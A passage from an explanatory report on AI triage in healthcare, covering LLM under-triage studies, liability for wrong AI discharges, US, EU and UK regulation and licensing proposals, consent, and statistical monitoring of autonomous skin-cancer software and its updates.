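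*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on three small open models, found that multiple choice lowered one model's accuracy by 17 percentage points and raised the others' by 10 and 7. A simple statistical test of a model's internal activity as it processed the patient's story could tell almost perfectly whether the case was an emergency, whichever format the prompt used. That information was weaker at the point where the model chose a letter. This suggests that some errors arise when a model turns its assessment into one of the permitted answers.

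Free text also allows conditional advice instead of a single triage level. For one patient, the advice from one of the models was to go to an emergency department if their blood pressure was above 180/120 and to a clinic the same day if it was somewhat lower, which someone with a monitor at home could act on.

The free-text results are probably the better guide for someone chatting with an AI. In an autonomous service, however, booking software has to put each patient in one queue or another, so it must turn the model's assessment into something very like a letter from A to D. A model that gives good advice in conversation may therefore not book the right appointment, so a hospital or GP practice should test the whole system, including that last step.

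### Older and newer chatbots

Tests on other cases suggest that newer systems still under-triage, but less often. An early comparison, *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD*, used data from 37 emergency department patients and counted advice as unsafe if it was less urgent than physicians thought necessary. By this measure, 41% of answers from ChatGPT 3.5 and 22% from ChatGPT 4.0 were unsafe, compared with 19% from WebMD and 14% from Ada, two conventional symptom checkers.

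A more recent study of questions about breathing problems, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, found under-triage in 8% of high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 16% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% from Grok 4.1. Each model gave only 50 high-risk responses, so the true figure for ChatGPT-5.5 could be from about 3% to 19%. Over-triage occurred in 5% to 7% of each model's 150 responses, far below ChatGPT Health's rate for patients who could stay at home. The cases were different, so the comparison is weak evidence of which chatbot is safer.

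In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that these systems should be judged by how they perform in actual triage, where he thinks clinicians currently do better. Written cases supply facts that the AI would otherwise have to gather, and Wachter doubts it can yet do that alone.

### Two thousand real messages

Basu and colleagues tested AI on real messages from patients in Virginia, Washington state and Ohio. The patients were enrolled in Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians read each of 2,000 messages and found that 165 (8.2%) described a hazard, such as an obstetric problem, a child's overdose or worsening substance use.

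The researchers tested whether any of 13 tools could sort the messages without a physician. They set a minimum of 80% for both sensitivity and specificity, based on the pivotal trial of the retinal software IDx-DR. The tools included keyword rules, classifiers trained on other messages from the same service, and three recent language models instructed to put safety first and escalate when in doubt.

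| | Sensitivity, 41 messages written by physicians | Sensitivity, real messages | Specificity, real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | 32.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.5% | 29.7% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 1.8% | 99.5% |
| Best balanced single tool | not given | 59.4% | 59.2% |
| Best balanced combination | not given | 68.5% | 57.5% |

No single tool reached the target, and neither did any of the 217 ensembles (in which several tools vote) or 156 cascades (in which two tools must both flag a message) that the researchers tried. The figure for the best single tool is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose its cut-off after seeing the results.

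Two leading language models found more than 80% of the hazards in simulated messages written by physicians, but less than a third of those in real messages, as the first two columns show. This gap is the most important finding for anyone relying on simulated cases. Showing GPT-5.5 and Claude similar labelled examples raised their sensitivity to 100% on the physicians' messages but lowered it on the real ones.

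Real patients wrote more simply and used far more colloquial language, which may explain part of the gap. The models may also have applied a narrower definition of a hazard than the physicians did. But the trained classifiers learned from the physicians' labels and still ranked messages only slightly better than chance, with AUCs of about 0.6. In emergency departments, where nurses can measure vital signs, the pooled AUC was 0.874. Still, the three physicians usually agreed about which messages were hazardous, which suggests that short messages can contain enough information to identify hazards.

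The study could understate how well AI would perform in practice. Each tool received a single message and could not ask a follow-up question, which might have revealed a hazard. The patients were also unusual even among adults on Medicaid, visiting emergency departments about four times as often as average.

### When most messages still need a clinician

Basu and colleagues also looked for designs that would miss few hazards if a clinician reviewed every message the AI flagged. Two designs met their lower target, which set a minimum only for sensitivity. The first, a simple statistical model based on the words in the message, found 85.5% of hazards. For every 1,000 messages, it flagged 729 and missed 12.0 hazards. The second flagged a message for clinician review if at least two of the 13 tools flagged it. It found 93.9% of hazards, and for every 1,000 messages it flagged 878 and missed 5.0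 hazards.

Both designs miss fewer hazards than a tool that only just met the autonomous target of 80% sensitivity, which would miss 16.5 per 1,000. But they achieve this mostly by sending nearly everything to a clinician. If each had cleared the same number of messages at random, the first would have missed about 22 hazards instead of 12, and the second about 10 instead of 5.

The messages they cleared were therefore still about half as likely as an average message to contain a hazard. In the earlier example of urgent skin referrals, the patients DERM cleared were about one-sixteenth as likely to have cancer as the average referred patient (0.38% versus 6%).

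Whether clearing these messages is worthwhile depends on how many unnecessary reviews would be as bad as one missed hazard, the same ratio that net benefit uses. One of the tools in the study learned from a rule that treated a missed hazard as 25 times as bad as a false alarm. The table applies this ratio to both designs and to a service in which clinicians read every message. It assumes that clinicians recognise every hazardous message they read.

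| Per 1,000 messages | Clinician reads | Hazards missed | Hazard rate in cleared messages | Total harm, in unnecessary reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 0 | none cleared | 918 |
| Word-based screen | 729 | 12.0 | 4.4% | 959 |
| At least two of 13 tools | 878 | 5.0 | 4.1% | 926 |

If a missed hazard counts as much as 25 unnecessary reviews, reading every message does slightly less harm than either design. The first design does less harm than reading everything only when that ratio is below about 22, and the second only when it is below about 23. Most services would probably set the ratio much higher, because reading a text message is quick and a missed hazard could be a child's overdose.

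The AI therefore does little triage as a filter, but it could help clinicians decide which messages to read first. The 120 messages that seven or more tools flagged had a hazard rate of 25%, compared with 4% among those that one tool or none flagged. The quarter of messages that at least four tools flagged contained almost half of the hazards. Clinicians could start with that quarter and still read the rest, though those messages would wait longer.

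This kind of ordering helps most when messages arrive faster than staff can read them. The order hardly matters if clinicians can clear the queue within an hour, but it could matter a great deal if they need two days, including to patients whose hazards the tools ranked near the bottom. Basu and colleagues did not measure how long clinicians took or whether they became less attentive. With the first design, about 90% of flagged messages would be false alarms, so clinicians could easily start treating flags as meaningless.

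### Appointments in English general practice

Some GP practices in England now use AI to judge how urgent online requests are and suggest where to send them. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation*, Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues (2026) set out plans for a rapid evaluation of these systems, within a research programme funded by the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR). They name Klinik, Visiba and Patchs among the products in use, and warn that it can be hard to judge how robust these tools are beyond what their advertising claims.

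In the systems Shaw and colleagues describe, AI organises and prioritises requests, but a person makes the final decision. Fully automated triage would allocate appointments with little or no human involvement, which is what Smart Triage, a product for English practices, is meant to do. Shaw and colleagues say that such systems are not yet widespread in the NHS.

Automated booking can do harm even when every patient gets an appointment. If the software gives a patient with a serious illness a routine appointment in two weeks, the patient may see no reason to ring again. If it gives too many people same-day appointments, the practice runs out of them by mid-morning. NHS 111, the national advice line, has long accepted some overly urgent referrals to avoid delaying care for serious illness. When information is limited, its fixed rules may send people to a higher level of care as a precaution.

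Much remains unknown about how AI would change this balance. Shaw and colleagues report that existing digital symptom checkers are between about 48% and 90% accurate, and that more research is needed to compare AI's mistakes with those of people doing triage. Most studies of AI triage come from hospitals, while those in primary care often discuss expected rather than measured benefits. Digital systems can save time at one stage but create work at another, for example when staff have to correct a booking.

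Patients with limited English, a disability or an unreliable internet connection may also struggle to complete an online form, and some forms time out before a slow typist can finish. The software's error rate doesn't include patients who give up. But a system that works in several languages could make it easier for some people to ask for help.

The evaluation will run until the end of January 2027. The researchers plan to review the literature, interview patients, staff and suppliers, observe how practices use the tools, and hold workshops about what good AI triage would look like. These methods should show why a system works in one practice and fails in another, but they will not measure rates of under-triage and over-triage.

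Measuring those rates would require a different study. Clinicians could judge the urgency of a random sample of requests without seeing the software's decision, and researchers could then follow the patients to see who needed emergency care. Such a study would need far fewer patients than a similar study of skin cancer. If hazards were as common as in the Medicaid messages and the software missed 15% of them, about 2,400 requests would be enough to observe 30 misses.

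## Responsibility, consent and monitoring

Suppose DERM labels the growing mole on the woman's calf benign, the hospital discharges her, and ten months later a surgeon removes a melanoma. Whether a dermatologist checked the discharge would partly determine whom she could sue and how easily.

### Who answers for a wrong discharge

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes the position in English law. If a dermatologist approved the discharge, the patient's easiest claim is that the dermatologist was negligent. The hospital would pay, because an employer is liable for its employees' negligence (vicarious liability), but the patient would still have to show that the dermatologist was at fault. The patient could also sue the hospital for its own failings, such as not training staff to use the software.

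If the discharge took effect without a second read, no clinician made a decision that she could challenge. She could argue that the hospital ran the service negligently, for example by photographing a kind of lesion that DERM is not meant to assess. Otherwise she would have to claim against the manufacturer. Lawton and colleagues explain that this is difficult because she would need expensive experts to find and prove a defect in opaque software, and because software supplied without hardware appears not to count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

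If the manufacturer promises a sensitivity of 95%, software that misses one melanoma in 20 is working as described, so a missed melanoma does not by itself prove that the software is defective.

| | With a second read | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Usual defendant, for approving the discharge | Made no decision on this patient |
| Hospital | Pays for the clinician's negligence | Answers for how it ran and monitored the service |
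| Manufacturer | Possible defendant, but a harder target | Main alternative to the hospital, if the patient can prove a defect |

An autonomous service could therefore miss fewer cancers than dermatologists do, while the patients whose cancers it misses could have legal claims that are harder to prove. The EU has tried to address this problem with its 2024 product liability directive, which member states must apply from December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove, but it does not apply in England.

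In the United States, hospitals may bear more of the responsibility. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), an opinion article in JAMA, discusses guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI. A physician facing a lawsuit could cite that guidance to argue that the hospital was responsible for the AI. That seems fair to a physician who had no say in choosing the software, though a small hospital may be no better at testing it than the physician is.

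### Blame without control

Lawton and colleagues call a clinician in this position a "liability sink", who absorbs blame for the software as a heat sink absorbs heat. In the earlier example of 1,000 skin referrals, the AI clears 661 people, three of whom have cancer. A reviewer who catches 60% of such mistakes reduces the expected number of missed cancers from three to 1.2. She is the most likely defendant for the mistakes that remain, even though the AI made them.

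A dermatologist who checks an AI's decisions has been compared to the driver of a partly automated car. In many Tesla crashes, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to act. A dermatologist has more time. Second readers in England overturn 40% to 50% of DERM's discharges, so they have real control, at least where they have time to look properly.

Fear of blame may be one reason reviewers overturn so many of the AI's decisions. If a liability rule holds them responsible for missed melanomas but not for unnecessary assessments, it encourages them to send harmless moles back into the pathway.

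Uncertainty about blame can also stop clinicians from using good advice. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a psychiatrist said that the lack of any law on the question "makes every AI-assisted decision feel like standing on sand". But *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* warns that if clinicians share responsibility with developers and hospitals, they may feel less accountable and check the AI less carefully.

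### The case for making manufacturers liable

The manufacturer sets the cut-offs, writes the updates and knows most about how the software fails. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that present law gives software companies no incentive to make their systems safer than profit requires, because they are unlikely to have to pay when an output is wrong. Regulators can stop a dangerous doctor from practising, but they have no equivalent power over a software company. The argument is strongest for autonomous systems, since no clinician has a chance to catch a mistake. The maker of the retinal software LumineticsCore already accepts liability for its results by contract.

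Liability would change how a company sets its software, sometimes for the worse. Walton and colleagues estimate that DERM without a second read would wrongly discharge about two melanomas or squamous cell carcinomas per 1,000 lesions. If one in ten of those led to an award of £100,000, the company would pay an average of £20 per lesion assessed, and could save £10 of that by halving the misses. If it did so by flagging another 100 harmless lesions, the hospital would pay for the extra assessments and more patients would worry needlessly. A contract could correct this by also charging the company for false alarms above an agreed rate.

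Another proposal, which Lawton and colleagues attribute to Smith and Fotheringham, is an insurance pool that clinicians and software companies both pay into. Patients could then be compensated without having to prove whether the clinician or the company was at fault. Contributions would need to reflect each system's record, or a careless company would pay no more than a careful one.

### American rules on software

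The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives four conditions that software must meet to fall outside the rules for medical devices. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms and test results, and make its recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

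Software that analyses photographs of moles or retinas fails the first condition, so it is a device even if a specialist checks every result. The clinician's role matters much more for software that works from written records. One of the FDA's examples is a tool that recommends either conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon for chronic low back pain. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for this tool if a professional reviews the recommendation. A similar tool for acute back pain after an injury remains a regulated device, because the patient may need immediate care.

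The FDA reasons that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the software's basis for it, which matters for emergency triage. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. It also notes that the revised guidance focuses on tools for professionals. Software that advises patients directly still meets the definition of a device, though the FDA may choose not to enforce the requirements under other policies.

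American device regulations also have separate categories for some imaging software:

| Software | American category | Can its decision take effect alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Moves urgent scans up a radiologist's list | Radiological triage and notification, class II | No, it may not remove a case from the reading queue |
| Screens retinal photographs for disease | Retinal diagnostic software, class II | Yes, if the FDA authorised it for that use |
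| Recommends referral for chronic back pain from notes | Decision support, device rules not enforced | No |

Both imaging categories are Class II, meaning moderate risk, although only one allows autonomous decisions. Software that clears normal chest X-rays would not fit the triage category, because clearing an X-ray removes it from the queue.

According to The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine*, neither the FDA nor any state licensing board allows a fully autonomous AI to practise medicine. Retinal screening systems are compatible with that statement because they make one narrow decision. A system that questioned patients about any complaint and chose their treatment would go much further.

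### European classes and the AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies diagnostic software by the harm a wrong decision could do. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A second read doesn't by itself put the software in a lower class.

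The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI for emergency patient triage and many medical devices. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) explain in *AEGIS* that manufacturers must satisfy both laws. The Act's provisions on human oversight require that the people in charge of a system be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. These provisions do not require a clinician to review every patient. A hospital could argue that it oversees an autonomous service by monitoring results and keeping the power to switch it off, but switching it off would not help a patient the software had already discharged.

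Hospitals have more time than the EU first planned to prepare for the AI Act's high-risk duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that these duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Emergency triage falls in the first group, and AI in medical devices falls in the second.

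### Licensing AI like a clinician

Wachter and Emanuel disagree about whether AI alone will give the best care, but agree that existing rules do not suit it. In April 2026, they and Alon Bergman, a health economist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed a licensing system in JAMA. It would apply to AI that makes decisions about care "without per-case clinician review", according to the definition reproduced in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Hodges, 2026).

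Bergman explained the steps to Penn LDI, the university's health policy institute, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The AI would first have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three parts of the American medical licensing examination and any relevant specialist exams. It would then work in the clinic under supervision, with clinicians reviewing a set number of its cases. If it did well enough, it would get a licence for specific tasks in that setting, such as taking histories and recommending next steps, but not prescribing. The licence would last one or two years and could be renewed.

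A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, would certify systems, and states would have to accept its certificates. Clinics and hospitals would still have to test each system on their own patients and report harm. Bergman wants to license AI in the setting where it is used because "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer". Experience in the Thai eye clinics supports him, since software that performed well in the laboratory rejected photographs taken in rooms that were not dark enough.

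The examinations are the weakest part of the plan. The language models that did well on messages written by physicians but missed most of the hazards in real patients' messages would look competent in an exam with tidy cases. The supervised period is a better test, provided it includes enough seriously ill patients.

Some doctors object to any removal of the clinician. When Iowa legislators considered licences for autonomous AI, Dennis Tibben of the Iowa Independent Physician Group said that a trained human should serve as "a safety check" (Iowa Public Radio, *House bill would expand AI use in health care*, 2026). The only speaker in favour, a lobbyist for the Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank, said that autonomous AI could help close gaps in care in underserved areas. A licence would not settle this disagreement, because it would show that an AI is competent without showing that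 it does better alone than a clinician working with it.

Rittenberg (2025), responding to a licensing proposal by Eric Bressman and colleagues, thinks that existing frameworks can adequately regulate many single-purpose applications. These would include software for retinal screening or mole assessment, where researchers can measure false positives and false negatives for one task. A licence makes more sense for a general system that might have to handle any medical complaint.

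The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model law for American states, would create a licensing board of technologists and clinicians. Any rule restricting what AI may do would need a two-thirds majority, so a minority of the board could block a safety restriction. New York legislators have taken a more restrictive approach, with a bill that compares clinical AI to a person practising medicine without a licence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026). Its author, a physician who has joined an AI company, favours regulation that would let such systems operate. Bressman told Penn LDI that states should set clear standards themselves and not let developers choose the terms.

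### What patients should know, and what refusal costs

Patients cannot make an informed choice about an autonomous discharge unless they know that no clinician will look at their case. They also need to know how often an all-clear is wrong, which a figure such as "95% sensitivity" does not show because it covers only people with cancer. For DERM, Walton and colleagues' figures imply about eight wrong all-clears in 523, mostly for slow-growing basal cell carcinomas. Staff should also tell patients which lesions were not photographed and what changes to come back for.

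There is less agreement about assistive AI. California now requires disclosure when AI is involved. Stand for Health Freedom's *The PATIENT AI Act Needs a Patient Rights Framework* (2026), a letter from an American advocacy group, asks Congress to require disclosure whenever AI materially influences a diagnosis or recommendation, and explicit consent, beyond a general consent to treatment, for autonomous services. The group also wants patients to be able to refuse without losing coverage, and to have a human alternative.

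People who choose a human assessment over an autonomous one will probably wait longer than those who accept the AI, but they should wait no longer than they would have without it if the AI shortens the dermatologists' list. Suppose a hospital offers autonomous assessment to 1,000 people and 14% refuse, in line with the 86% consent on one English pathway. The 140 who refuse need a dermatologist. If the AI discharges 30% of the other 860, it removes 258 people from the dermatologists' list, leaving 742 instead of 1,000.

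That depends on the hospital keeping its dermatologists. If it cuts clinics because the AI is handling more patients, refusing the AI could mean waiting months, and a worried patient might accept it only to avoid the wait. A fair rule would give people who refuse the same deadline as other urgent patients. Hospitals could check compliance by publishing separate waiting times for those who accept and those who refuse.

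### How many discharges to follow

A hospital that removes the second read loses its quickest way of finding missed cancers. Surgeons rarely biopsy a mole that the AI has cleared, so the hospital learns of most misses only when the patient returns or another hospital diagnoses the cancer.

Suppose the true miss rate among discharged patients is p. The probability that n patients include no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains reasonably consistent with finding none is the one that makes this probability 5%:

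(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is very nearly the natural logarithm of 20. If a hospital follows 600 discharges fully and finds no missed cancer, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is 3/600, or 0.5%. With 100 discharges, the limit would be 3%. By the same calculation, a perfect record in 200 cases during the licensing proposal's supervised period would still be compatible with an error rate of 1.5%.

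A single miss makes the target harder to reach:

| Misses found | Upper limit if the hospital followed 600 | Discharges needed for a limit of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 600 |
| 1 | 0.8% | 950 |
| 2 | 1.0% | 1,260 |
| 3 | 1.3% | 1,550 |

Even safe software would often fail the test with 600 patients. By Walton and colleagues' estimates, about 0.38% of DERM's discharges would be melanomas or squamous cell carcinomas. At that rate, a hospital that followed 600 discharges would find 2.3 such cancers on average, and would find none only about one time in ten. It would need to follow about 20,000 discharges to have an 80% chance of showing that a true rate of 0.38% is below 0.5%.

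It is also important to trace every patient. If the hospital can trace only 300 of its 600 patients, the limit is 1%, and the other 300 may include some who had cancer and went elsewhere.

Counting too early is just as misleading. A hospital might discharge 2,000 people evenly over a year, ten of whom have cancer. If each missed cancer is equally likely to be found at any time in the two years after discharge, the hospital would know of only two or three by the end of the first year. It would calculate a miss rate of about 0.13% when the true rate was 0.5%.

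Tracking referral rates gives staff an earlier warning. At a hospital with 400 urgent skin referrals a month, a rise in the share discharged from 30% to 38% would be more than three times the usual random variation. Staff would notice within weeks, but would still have to find out whether the software was missing cancers or GPs were referring healthier patients.

### Drift and repeated errors

Software can perform worse over time even if no one changes it. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (2026) notes that health data are likely to change over time, which may affect a device's performance. Covariate shift is a change in the input data, such as when a new camera produces different images. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between the input data and the disease, such as when a treatment alters how a condition looks. The share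 of patients with the disease can also change, such as when a publicity campaign brings in many worried people with harmless moles.

A dermatologist who keeps making the same mistake puts her own patients at risk, but software can repeat a mistake at every hospital that uses it. Suppose 18 trusts each discharge 1,000 people a year and an update doubles the miss rate from 0.4% to 0.8%. Each trust would have about eight misses instead of four, which could easily be chance, but together they would have about 144 instead of 72, which is too large a rise to attribute to chance. Hospitals therefore need to pool their results, while still checking each site separately in case one has a faulty camera.

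National reporting systems are poorly suited to detecting gradual deterioration in AI devices, because it does not qualify as an adverse event and so nobody has to report it. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review by Babic and colleagues of 943 adverse events in the FDA's database, involving 823 AI devices.

### Approving the next version

Most medical AI stays fixed between updates. Since August 2025, FDA guidance has described plans in which a manufacturer specifies future changes and how it will test them. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The EU AI Act also allows some predetermined changes, but the EU has no equivalent approval route. The draft PATIENT AI Act would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026).

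Afdideh and colleagues designed AEGIS to turn such plans into specific rules. Each time a developer retrains a model, AEGIS tests it on a fixed set of patients and compares new data with old. AEGIS then approves the new version, approves it with conditions, sends it for clinical review or rejects it. A separate alarm signals when the version already in use may be unsafe.

The researchers tried this on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They set a minimum sensitivity of 65% and required clinical review if sensitivity fell more than 1.5 percentage points below the original model's. Some later updates used data the researchers had deliberately altered.

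| Update | Data | Sensitivity | Drift score (0 to 1) | New version | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original | 72.3% | 0 | Approved | No |
| 6 | From a second hospital | 80.9% | 0.41 | Approved with conditions | No |
| 7 | Second hospital's data mixed into training | 70.2% | 0 | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | Small batch with extreme values | 69.7% | 1 | Approved | Yes |
| 10 | Large corrupted batch | 42.8% | 1 | Rejected | Yes |

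Update 8 shows a weakness in AEGIS, which approved it even though it was less sensitive than update 7, which went to clinical review. A simpler version of the rules, without the alarm, would have sent both for review. A hospital might reasonably want a clinician to look at the new model as well as the alarm.

In a separate test on data from two real hospitals, the drift score raised no false alarms but needed large batches. At the threshold for minor drift, it detected none of the differences between the hospitals in batches of 100 patients, 11% in batches of 200, and all of them in batches of 500. An NHS trust with 4,320 suspected skin cancer referrals a year would take about six weeks to fill a batch of 500. The score also measures only covariate shift, so it could stay at zero while the disease itself changed. Afdideh and colleagues describe AEGIS as a proof of concept and the thresholds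 as illustrative.

DERM's April 2022 update shows why the choice of threshold matters. The update lowered DERM's sensitivity for all the lesions it was meant to refer by at least three percentage points, enough to trigger clinical review under a tolerance like the one in the sepsis test. But DERM also cleared far more harmless lesions, which spared many patients an unnecessary assessment. Reviewers might have rejected the update if they had looked only at sensitivity, and would have missed the fall in sensitivity if they had looked only at the discharge rate.

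If a hospital has to switch off the current version of the AI and has no safe replacement, dermatologists must take over the AI's cases immediately. At a trust with 4,320 referrals a year where the AI discharges 30%, they would have about 25 more patients a week.
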